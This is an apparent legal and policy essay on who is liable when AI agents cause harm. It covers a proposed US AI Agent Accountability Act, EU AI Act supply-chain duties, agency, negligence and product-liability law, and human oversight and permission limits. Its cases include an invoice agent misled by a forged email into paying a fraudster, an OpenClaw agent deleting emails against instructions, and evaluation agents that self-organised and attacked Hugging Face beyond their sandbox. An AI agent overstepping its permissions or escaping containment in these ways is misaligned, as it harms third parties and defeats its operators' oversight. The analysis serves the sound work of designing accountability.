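Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican who had chaired the September hearing, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the CFAA so that companies could be liable for an agent's hacking even if they did not intend it. According to the news site MeriTalk, the bill sets different tests for operators, who run an agent, and developers, who build it.

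| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowingly runs the agent | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Fault | The agent "recklessly" causes hacking damage or loss | Failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking |
| Liability | Criminal and civil | Criminal and civil |

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. Victims could presumably use the CFAA's existing civil claim, with its $5,000 threshold.

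The operator test is hard to apply as described, because recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and the law does not recognise a conscious state of mind in software. It is also unclear how much the operator must know. Under MeriTalk's wording, knowingly running the agent seems to be enough. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, instead describes an operator who knows that the agent will recklessly cause harm, a version of the test that would cover few companies.

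Hawley's outline suggests a more workable reading. In a newspaper article before the announcement, he wrote that users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Under this reading, a court would look for recklessness in the company's decisions rather than in the agent.

### The invoice agent and the unreleased model

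Because the bill is about hacking, it does not cover harmful actions that an agent takes with valid permission. It would not help the firm whose agent paid €4,800 to a fraudster, because the firm owned the account and had given the agent its credentials. The payment is close to the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, but it is the wrong kind of loss, since the Act is concerned mainly with the cost of dealing with a computer intrusion.

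Suppose instead that an invoice is missing. The agent finds a supplier's administrator password in an old email, logs in to the site and accidentally locks out the supplier's other customers. The supplier spends $8,000 on repairs. The firm is probably not liable under the current CFAA, because nobody at the firm intended the agent to enter the site.

Under Hawley's reading of the operator test, the result would depend on what the firm knew. A firm that had never considered the passwords in its mailbox would be careless but probably not reckless. If the agent had used a password it had found the month before and the firm had left it running unchanged, the supplier would have a much better case against the firm.

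The developer test would be easier to meet. After the summer's incidents, the maker of a capable coding agent could hardly deny having reason to know that the agent might hack, so the dispute would be about safeguards. A check that stopped the agent from using any credential its operator had not granted would have prevented this break-in, and leaving it out seems hard to defend. The developer would have a better defence if the firm had switched the check off.

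The bill fits an unreleased model better than the AI Act does, because the Act's research exclusion often depends on whether a model has reached the market. The bill's developer test depends on the agent's abilities, so it could apply during an evaluation, provided the bill's definition of a developer does not require a release. OpenAI would clearly meet the knowledge requirement, because it was running the evaluation to measure how well its models could hack.

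It is less clear whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI had left out filters that would have stopped the agents from hacking, but a hacking test cannot work if the model refuses to hack. Sensible safeguards would therefore focus on containment, such as a sandbox with no internet access, live monitoring and a rule for stopping the test after an alarm. OpenAI did have sandboxes, and it could argue that it had reason to trust them before the alert of 27 June. That argument is much weaker for the tests it resumed on 7 July. That date also matters under the operator test, since OpenAI was running the agents too. Someone who has been warned is easier to call reckless, though probably not if they misunderstood the warning.

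### Objections to the bill

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion article, compares the bill to making car manufacturers pay when a robber escapes in one of their cars. This is a fair point about customers who deliberately misuse an agent, though the bill's developer test could cover some of those cases. But the comparison fails for Hugging Face, where no one was deliberately misusing the agent. Hawley answers that companies that recklessly make a dangerous product should pay for the harm it causes.

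The same article warns that heavy liability would discourage development while the United States competes with China. Republican senators at the hearing also stressed the need to keep up with China. Hawley predicts that liability would simply make developers take more care in how they train their agents. Neither side offered figures. The cost would depend heavily on what safeguards courts accepted as reasonable, which developers could not know in advance.

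That uncertainty matters more because the bill carries criminal penalties. Murphy says it would force the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly or face prison. But "had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are close to the ordinary tests for negligence, so an executive might go to prison without having known of the danger. American law occasionally allows this, as in the Clean Water Act, which punishes negligent pollution with up to a year in prison. Capping sentences at a similar length would partly address the objection to imprisoning executives for negligence, and imposing only civil liability would remove it.

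Security researchers have a different reason to worry. They build agents to find weaknesses in software by attacking it, so they know that their agents can hack. Testing a system with its owner's consent is not unauthorised access, but an agent may stray beyond the agreed target. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the CFAA, but that policy does not bind the state attorneys general who could sue under the bill. An explicit exemption would help, but it would have to require proper containment. Otherwise, OpenAI could claim it for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

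A knowledge requirement can also discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities. A "reason to know" standard reduces this problem, because a developer could not escape liability just by refusing to run an obvious test. It does not eliminate the problem, since the results of a thorough test would still make the plaintiff's case easier to prove.

Open models are the hardest case for "reasonable safeguards" because their developers cannot monitor copies on other people's computers, and users can strip out the built-in restrictions. If a court expected continuous monitoring, no developer could safely publish a capable model. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that such models strengthen defence and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open models are more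 likely to have the opposite effect.

The bill as announced is not a ban, and a court could decide what is reasonable for a model that its developer cannot recall. It might ask whether the developer tested the model for hacking before release and held back a version that was too capable. The operator test would still apply to anyone who downloaded and ran the model. It would cover the small IT company with administrator credentials for 60 clients only if the company's agent hacked into something. If the agent instead deleted the wrong backups using access the clients had granted, the company would be in much the same position as the invoice firm.

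## Who answers when several companies supply the parts

Hacking law does not help the invoice firm, and the firm will probably never find the fraudster. To recover any of its €4,800, it has to seek compensation from the companies that supplied the model, the agent and the accounting software.

### What each company knew and could have prevented

| Company | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could have done |
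|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Models can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction | The model's training | Train the model to distrust emails that announce new bank details |
| Agent provider | Customers would connect mailboxes and payment tools | The loop, the standing instructions and the kinds of tool allowed | Make the agent wait for approval before changing bank details |
| Deploying firm | Its supplier's usual account and phone number | The permissions and the order to pay | Withhold permission to change bank details, or ring the supplier |
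| Accounting-software supplier | The old account, the new account and how quickly the payment followed the change | Its own checks on requests | Hold any payment to an account changed that day |

Each of the four could have stopped the payment fairly easily, but none had all the facts. The accounting-software supplier never saw the forged email, and the model developer had never heard of the firm. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem: several companies shape what an agent does, and knowledge, control and responsibility are so scattered among them that none has a complete view of the risk. The bank also lacked some of the facts. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare a payee's name with the account number, so the bank may well have returned a warning, but perhaps only the agent received it.

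The AI Act relies heavily on companies passing information down the supply chain. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the last company also needs the technical means to monitor and override the agent. For example, a warning in the manual that the model sometimes acts on forged emails would not have stopped the payment.

### Where the AI Act leaves the tool supplier

The accounting-software supplier is neither a provider nor a deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues think such suppliers may be the hardest part of the many-hands problem, since an agent's abilities and risks depend so much on its tools. The Act's main remedy is the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires when a tool is part of a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this requirement does not cover tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence,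 unless they are general-purpose models.

Suppose a provider sells a recruitment agent, which is high-risk, and the agent checks applicants' qualifications in another company's database. A good agreement between the two companies might give the provider error rates, access for testing and a month's notice of changes. If the database company broke its promises, the provider could sue.

However, an applicant who lost a job because of a database error could not normally enforce that agreement. Article 25(4) also does not oblige the database company to make its service safer for agents, since the agreement exists to help the provider comply. A large supplier may refuse to negotiate with a small agent company. If the agent found the database through a web browser, the two companies may not know about each other. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank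 report, says real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act suggest. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but these would be voluntary, and Gardhouse and colleagues question whether they would produce enough cooperation.

A firm that uses a general agent to rank applicants can take on a provider's duties without having built anything. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider must give the firm technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. Such an exclusion could leave the firm with a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

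Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, point out that the duty to cooperate does not extend to the developer of the underlying model, which holds the information about training data that the new provider needs. They would extend the duty to model developers. They wrote in April, before the July amendments, which do not seem to have closed this gap.

### Agency law and the contracts an agent makes

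American agency law treats software as its user's instrument, so legally the firm itself paid the fraudster. Electronic-transactions law has a similar effect on contracts. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and under its section 14 two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The EU's E-Commerce Directive requires member states to allow electronic contracts, but Hacker and Holweg point out that it has no general rule on who is bound when a fully autonomous system makes the contract, so national law has to decide.

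In the case of the man whose agent agreed to a Davos sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, Yao's crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the man shared with the agent or a means the agent chose without consulting him. That seems the right question for a dispute between the man and the agent's provider. But the other party to the deal could not see his instructions, and contract law often protects someone who reasonably relied on an agent's apparent authority.

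Hacker and Holweg would largely keep that protection. Under the EU regime they propose, a user's private limits on an agent would bind outsiders only if they knew or should have known about them. Each agent would therefore carry a standard statement of its authority, with a colour code for people and a machine-readable certificate for other software. The law would also list deals that agents may not make, or may make only with extra safeguards, such as selling a company's core assets or making commitments above perhaps €1 million. The Davos sponsorship was far below that amount, so the man would have depended on the colour code.

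A colour code could also help companies avoid responsibility to their customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable because its website chatbot had given misleading information about bereavement fares. Hacker and Holweg suggest that the chatbot could have carried a notice that it had no authority to grant rebates, which would have voided any promise of a rebate. But the airline might have lost anyway, because the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, and the chatbot could still have given information under the notice.

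Agency law also gives human agents duties of loyalty and care. A bookkeeper who sent €4,800 to a stranger might lose their job, but an employer cannot discipline software that way. Kolt finds agency law useful for identifying problems such as unequal information and excessive discretion, but doubts that its usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, adds that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with other parties that influence an agent. The invoice agent, for example, follows its provider's standing instructions as well as the firm's order. Lee would adapt agency law to cover these parties.

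Desai and Riedl (2026) would rely more on software engineering. They argue that the division between client and server already constrains AI agents, perhaps more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. The argument is convincing when a server refuses a request that exceeds the agent's credential. In the invoice case, though, the credential covered both requests, so the server had no reason to refuse.

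### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the firm would have to show that another company owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. Forged invoices are a common fraud, so an agent provider would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Yao accepts that foreseeing a general type of failure can help to establish a duty, but points out that this does not determine how to divide the fault.

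Yao's answer is to classify each stage of the interaction:

- If a person controls every step and uses the AI as a tool, the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- If a person and an agent plan together, courts can borrow from the law on independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation.
- If an agent changes its own subgoals or makes unvetted tool calls without checking with the user, courts can use strict product liability and the rule on "frolic and detour". Under that rule, an employer answers for an employee's small departures from the job but not for an independent venture.

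The order to pay overdue invoices was joint planning, because the firm set the goal and the agent chose the steps. The unconfirmed change of bank details looks more like drift, although the firm had given the agent permission to make it. A court might assign 50% of the blame to the firm, 30% to the agent provider and 20% to the accounting-software supplier. The firm would then recover €2,400.

The claim may not get that far because of the type of loss. American and English courts generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on a special responsibility towards the claimant. The model developer had no dealings with the firm, so it is probably safe from such a claim. The agent provider and the accounting-software supplier have contracts with the firm, and courts will usually look to those contracts first.

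### Product liability

Product liability does not require proof of carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, expressly including software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale and the foreseeable effect on it of other connected products, both of which matter for agents.

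The directive can cover tool suppliers that fall outside the AI Act's roles. A connected digital service counts as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without that service. The service's supplier can be liable if a defect in the service made the agent defective and the agent's manufacturer integrated the service or consented to its integration. The victim can then claim the whole loss from either company. It is less clear whether making an agent that supports an open standard, such as the Model Context Protocol, amounts to consenting to every service that customers connect.

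The rules on evidence also help claimants. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant does not. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect or causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption, but it cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party, such as a forger, also contributed to the damage.

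None of this helps the invoice firm, because the directive compensates only natural persons. They can claim for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A family whose agent erased its photographs could claim, but a dentist whose patient records disappeared could not. The list does not include money paid to the wrong account, so even the man in the Davos case would probably have no claim under the directive.

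The revised directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not mention software. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question for AI systems by classing them as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). But American product-liability law usually leaves purely financial losses to contract law, so this classification alone would do little for the invoice firm.

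### Contract terms that move the risk to customers

When a business has lost only money, its contract with the vendor will often decide who pays. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which works badly if the users have little practical control. Business software contracts commonly make the customer responsible for checking results, exclude indirect losses and cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. Under such a cap, a firm that pays €60 a month for its agent could claim at most €720.

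The revised directive prevents a manufacturer from using such terms against an injured person, but it does not protect a business that sues under its contract. In the United Kingdom, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts reject many unreasonable exclusions in a vendor's standard terms, even when the customer is a business. A court might find a €720 cap unreasonable, though it would also consider whether the firm could have bought insurance or obtained a better contract.

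### When one agent delegates to another

An agent delegates when it hands part of its task, and some of its authority, to another agent. Suppose the invoice agent passes the change of bank details to a specialist agent from a second company, and that agent asks a third company's agent to verify the account. Nobody at the firm chose this combination, and the firm may not know that the other two agents exist.

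In a 2026 blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that several liability rules fit such chains badly. The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts, but here an agent selected them while working. An employer's liability depends on identifying someone who authorised the act. Rules on joint wrongdoers require evidence of what each company contributed. California's AB 316 prevents all three companies from using the AI's autonomy as a defence, but it does not determine which of them should pay.

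Under human agency law, an agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and then answers for what the subagent does. These rules assume that the agent is a legal person, so they are hard to apply to a program that the law treats as an instrument. The closest existing rule may be in the GDPR, which requires a company that processes personal data on another's behalf to get authorisation before it brings in a subcontractor. But that rule covers companies and personal data, and does not limit what one AI agent may let another do.

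Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, found no definition of delegation in any of the six regimes they compared that October. Two of the six, the American NIST risk framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, are voluntary. The others are the EU AI Act, India's data-protection law, China's AI rules, and US federal and state law. The comparison divides an AI system into eight layers: source data, retrieval, model, output, memory, agent, action and feedback. It scores each regime from 0 to 3 on every layer:

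- 0 means that no provision covers the layer.
- 1 means indirect coverage or voluntary guidance.
- 2 means a duty of general scope.
- 3 means a specific, enforceable duty aimed at that layer.

Across the six regimes, source data and models both average a score of 2.3, actions average 0.8, and the agent layer averages 0.3. Four of the regimes score zero on the agent layer. One proposed explanation is that lawmakers wrote these rules during a debate about training data and how models behave. The AI Act, for example, regulates a system and its provider, but a chain of agents from several companies has no single provider.

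The scores reflect one reading of the law, and some are debatable. American law gets zero for the agent layer even though section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act deals directly with contracts made by electronic agents. Raising that score to 2 would double the layer's average to about 0.7, still below the average for actions. The scale also covers both voluntary guidance and law, which helps explain why the NIST framework scores higher than the AI Act on the last four layers, at 1.2 against 1.0. The comparison omits the United Kingdom and gives little weight to ordinary contract and negligence law.

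### Oversight of the software that coordinates agents

Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents. This software splits up a task, picks an agent for each part, passes files between agents, resolves conflicts and can pause for a person's approval. In the three-company example, it may hold the only record of the whole chain. The company that runs it can also decide which outside agents to admit. A mistake in the orchestration layer can spread to every agent it directs.

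Hacker and Holweg also consider a new legal category, the "GPAI agent", for general-purpose agents that many other companies build into their own products. Whoever assembled such an agent would have duties similar to those of a general-purpose model developer. They argue that fixing a widely shared agent once costs less than fixing every product that uses it, and that the software around a model can add risks of its own. An agent may also run on models too small for the Act's compute thresholds, or fall outside its high-risk uses, as with a coding agent that installs security updates on laptops worldwide.

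Their main argument against the category is that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose developer already has duties. They add that another set of rules would burden small firms, and that cybersecurity and liability law already cover some of the remaining risks. They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform, though the case for the new category may grow stronger.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their call for a "fundamental shift in oversight". Their three proposals for the AI Act would set schedules for human oversight, clarify when a deployer becomes a provider and give new providers access to model developers' information. None places a duty specifically on whoever runs the coordinating software. Their reliance on liability law also looks optimistic, since the revised directive does not cover purely financial losses. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI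 had not set up any software to coordinate the agents, which organised themselves on an improvised message board. A duty on the official coordinator would therefore not have covered them.

### Whether victims can prove their case

Supporters of ordinary liability point out that courts have long divided fault among several defendants. Yao argues that tort law already has the concepts it needs, including comparative fault and contribution between wrongdoers. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of scholarship, describes another argument, that causation problems with AI resemble those that medical malpractice law already handles. These arguments are fairly convincing for a single agent. The invoice firm has the forged email, its bank statement and probably the accounting software's history of changes. It lacks the text that the model received and produced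 in between, but the agent provider may have kept it, and an American court can order the provider to hand it over.

Yao's method depends on that text because its main evidence is the interaction log. Srinivasan objects that exchanges between agents are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct, and a court can't order a company to produce logs that don't exist. The EU directive has a similar weakness, because a defendant only has to disclose evidence it has. A company that kept no logs might therefore do better than one that kept good logs, unless the court applied the presumption for excessively difficult cases.

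Even if all three companies in the chain kept logs, each log might contain only a valid request and a normal reply. A court would need all three logs to find out where the wrong account number came from. Expert analysis could easily cost more than €4,800. Many such claims would therefore never reach court and would put little pressure on companies to take care.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Yao's rules for dividing fault depend on the records that Srinivasan wants the law to require. Srinivasan also suggests a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. This could help even before logging becomes compulsory, because it would give that developer, which is well placed to record the handoffs, a reason to do so. The invoice firm would still need a type of claim that covers lost money.

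## Human oversight and limits on what an agent may reach

Stopping the payment would have been much easier than recovering the €4,800. The law can try to prevent such losses by requiring a person to supervise the agent, or by limiting what the agent can read, change and spend. The AI Act has detailed rules on supervising high-risk systems but covers such limits in much less detail.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

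Article 14 is a design rule for providers. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider either builds these measures in or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

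- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 itself requires approval before action only when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical trait. Two people must then separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

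According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer that uses an AI agent for recruitment will have these duties from December 2027. The invoice firm's agent is probably not high-risk, so the firm would not have them.

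Deployers seem obliged to implement the human oversight measures that providers specify, including the more complex ones. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which implies that they will implement them. If the instructions for a recruitment agent require a recruiter to confirm each rejection, an employer who skips this step is not following them. Gardhouse and colleagues object that providers must design for oversight but nothing clearly obliges deployers to put the more complex measures into practice. That reading seems too pessimistic.

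The provider writes the instructions, and a provider that sells its agent on speed has little reason to ask for many checks. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* points out that the Act also gives deployers no framework for stating their own requirements before they buy, such as the boundaries an agent must stay within. A large employer can negotiate such terms in the contract, but a dentist probably can't.

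### Whether a person can keep up

Gardhouse and colleagues call it naive to assume that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and then halt or reverse it. The simplest problem is speed. If a bookkeeper needed 30 seconds to check each of the 40 emails, checking them would take 20 minutes, while the agent might finish the job in two. Several agents working at once would make this worse. A firm that paid someone to watch every step would also lose most of the savings it had hoped for.

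Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a kill switch works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it, which is often impossible for an agent in a new situation. This is a good objection to automatic switches, but Article 14 gives the stop button to a person, who can press it when anything looks odd. That person must still notice in time and understand what they are seeing. OpenAI's on-call staff learned of the agents' message board well before the attack on Hugging Face and advised against stopping the test. In the invoice case, the change of bank details and the payment might have been a second apart.

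Finally, reversing an agent's actions requires a safe state to return to. The invoice firm could restore the supplier's old bank details within a minute, but this would not bring back the money. Halting an agent halfway can also cause harm. If someone stopped the agent handling the delivery company's insurance after it cancelled the old policy but before it ordered the new one, the vans would be uninsured.

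These problems are much smaller for a system that only advises. A recruiter can disregard a bad ranking until the rejection letters go out, and the ranking doesn't change any other company's records. Article 14 suits that kind of system well, which is perhaps why it refers so often to "output".

### Approval for the steps that matter

A person doesn't have to watch every step if the agent asks for approval before the important ones. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss argue that organisations should define an agent's authority in advance and that the law should require human review at clear thresholds. They would set a higher standard for decisions about jobs, housing, healthcare and other essential interests. They consider oversight meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm.

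The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes one form of human oversight in which the agent works alone until it reaches a critical step, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.

This largely answers the objection about speed, but the result depends on which steps need approval. If only payments above €5,000 had needed it, the invoice agent would have paid the fraudster without approval. A €1,000 threshold would have sent the request to the bookkeeper, who would probably have approved it because the supplier was a regular one, the invoice was real and the amount was right.

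A rule for irreversible actions would have done no better. It would have covered the payment, which looked normal, but missed the change of bank details, which costs nothing and takes seconds to undo. Ranking actions by cost and reversibility would put that change in the lowest category, even though it made the fraud possible. Approval rules therefore also need to cover inexpensive, reversible steps that make a later loss possible, such as adding a payee, granting a permission or switching off a backup. This need not create much work. A firm that pays 300 invoices a month might change the bank details of five suppliers, and carefully checking those five changes by phone is easier than carefully approving all 300 payments.

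IMDA also warns that reviewers can develop alert fatigue, and suggests monitoring how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times are probably the better clue, because someone who approves 200 requests at two seconds each is not reading them, while a low override rate may just mean that the agent makes few mistakes.

### Limits on permissions

A limit on permissions works even if nobody is paying attention. The table applies four such limits to the invoice case.

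| Limit | How it would apply | Would it have stopped the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Least access | The agent can pay suppliers but cannot change their bank details | Yes |
| Spending cap | The agent cannot pay more than a set amount at once or in a day | Only if the cap was below €4,800 |
| Separate account | The agent logs in under its own name, not the bookkeeper's | Not by itself |
| Check by the receiving service | The accounting software holds the first payment to a new bank account until a person confirms it | Yes, if that person rang the supplier |

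Least access means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Here the request to change the bank details would have failed, and the €4,800 would have gone to the genuine supplier. But this works only if the accounting software lets the firm grant permission to make payments without permission to change bank details. If it offers only "view" and "full access", the firm cannot let the agent pay its suppliers without also letting it pay anyone else. A law requiring deployers to apply least access would therefore also have to require tool suppliers to offer separate permissions, and these suppliers mostly have no role under the AI Act. Access can also be wider than it looks, since an agent that can read a mailbox can read any password sent there.

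Spending caps limit a loss more reliably than they prevent one. A cap of €1,000 per payment would have blocked the fraudulent €4,800 payment, but also payment of many genuine invoices. A daily cap of €5,000 would have let the fraudulent payment through but blocked a second one of the same size that day.

Giving an agent its own account makes the other limits easier to apply. When an agent uses the bookkeeper's login, the accounting software cannot apply stricter rules to it, and the firm cannot cut it off without also locking out the bookkeeper. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run as a personal assistant, includes giving it dedicated credentials. A separate account is probably the least burdensome of the four limits to require by law.

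The receiving service can use its own checks to protect a firm that set its permissions carelessly, even if the service cannot tell an agent from a person. EU payment law already relies on such checks. Banks must normally confirm an electronic payment with two independent proofs of the customer's identity, and link the approval to a particular amount and payee. Exemptions exist, including for payees the customer has marked as trusted and for some secure automated processes that businesses use. These exemptions make payments easier for agents, so a legislator worried about agents might start by narrowing them.

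### Whether ordinary software already does this

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that online commerce already limits what agents can do. A shop's application programming interface (API), which specifies what another program's request must contain, may require a product number, an address, card details and proof of the user's identity. The shop then sends a request to the card company, which runs further checks, so a purchase goes through only if every service in the chain accepts it.

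Desai and Riedl's main example is Marla, a historian who asks an agent for books on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The cheapest copy of one book costs $24 million, because two sellers' pricing programs have been pushing each other's prices up. This happened on Amazon in 2011 to a book about flies. The agent tries to buy the book, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds Marla's credit limit. For smaller mistakes, they point to purchase alerts and to chargebacks, which let a customer contest a card payment afterwards. They add that shops and banks can refuse to deal with an agent company whose mistakes cause too many returns.

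The credit limit applies regardless of what the model outputs. This is an advantage over agency law and the best part of the argument.

But the example depends heavily on the absurd price. If the book cost $4,000 and Marla's limit was $10,000, the payment would go through. An alert or a chargeback would help only if she noticed, and bank transfers like the invoice firm's usually have no chargeback. A seller may also be happy with a mistaken purchase, although Desai and Riedl maintain that such purchases are in nobody's interest. The man whose agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos still paid nearly €4,000.

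The argument is weaker outside commerce. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and can enter any command the user could, including one that deletes files. No shop or bank is involved that would have a reason to refuse. Desai and Riedl accept that every API an agent can use adds to the risk of a mistake, and they cite a security researcher at Meta whose OpenClaw agent deleted her emails despite her instructions. They answer that the case studies of malicious behaviour by OpenClaw all began with malicious users. The attack on Hugging Face did not begin with a malicious user, and it did not need Hugging Face's cooperation.

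They count training models to be helpful, honest and harmless as another barrier, mainly against users who want to do harm. That training would not have protected the invoice firm, because paying a supplier is a harmless request. Their argument holds best where a service has its own money at stake and checks each request. Elsewhere, it is a good reason to require checks that nobody has yet had an incentive to build.

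### What share trading already requires

Financial regulators have long required checks of this kind for automated trading. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a single large sell order set off a chain of reactions among trading programs. Nugteren recounts that the crash temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although no individual system had malfunctioned. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped to end the fall, though five seconds was too short for any person to work out what was happening.

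That November the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, adopted its market access rule. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. The broker must have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks, so a customer cannot loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

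EU rules that have applied since 2018 place similar duties on firms that trade by algorithm. These firms must limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. They must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Among other duties, exchanges must be able to reject orders outside set limits and to halt trading.

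A rule that requires a control does not guarantee that the control will work. In August 2012 faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault, and nobody acted on them. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the last point before orders reached the market, and fined it $12 million.

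Much of this could carry over to agents. A law could require limits where an agent's requests enter another service, and put someone other than the agent's user in control of them. As well as money, a service could cap the number of records an agent deletes or emails it sends in an hour, much as trading firms cap their messages. An agent wiping a customer database would exceed such a cap, though the invoice agent would have stayed within it.

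The comparison fails in other ways. A trading program can do little except place, change and cancel orders, and each order has a price and a quantity that software can compare with a limit. A mail server cannot detect that an email reveals an engineer's surgery by checking a number. Trading also goes through licensed brokers and exchanges that regulators already supervise, whereas an agent may reach dozens of services with no supervised company in between. Stopping is also simpler in trading, because cancelling all open orders leaves a firm in a known, though perhaps expensive, position. There is no general equivalent for an agent halfway through reorganising a company's files.

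Payments are the most similar to trading, because they have amounts and pass through banks, so they would be a sensible place to start. Next could perhaps be the large cloud companies, which already control who can change what on their systems.

### Singapore and China

Singapore launched the first version of IMDA's framework on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

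The framework separates an agent's "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its "autonomy", how far it can decide what to do. A firm can therefore let a coding agent search every file on its own initiative without letting it change any. IMDA also advises enforcing approvals through the system where possible rather than through written instructions to the model, which someone may bypass or the model may "forget", a risk illustrated by the Meta researcher's deleted emails.

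One of IMDA's case studies is Dayos, a software company that replaced its IT help desk with an agent. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it:

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets and requests for access, go to the agent alone. The user who made the request confirms the solution, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.
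- For about 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it.
- The remaining 10%, including security changes and releases of new software to live systems, are off limits to the agent.

Dayos's tiers are a clear example of limits that depend on the action, but the lowest tier looks too generous. It classes password resets and access requests as fully reversible. An impostor who asked for a colleague's password would confirm that the problem was solved, and could copy many files before the next check. Cancelling the access later would not undo the copying.

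Three government bodies issued China's main text on agents on 8 May 2026. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. Users must keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to apply filing requirements, tests and product recalls. Office and entertainment agents mostly face self-assessment and industry rules.

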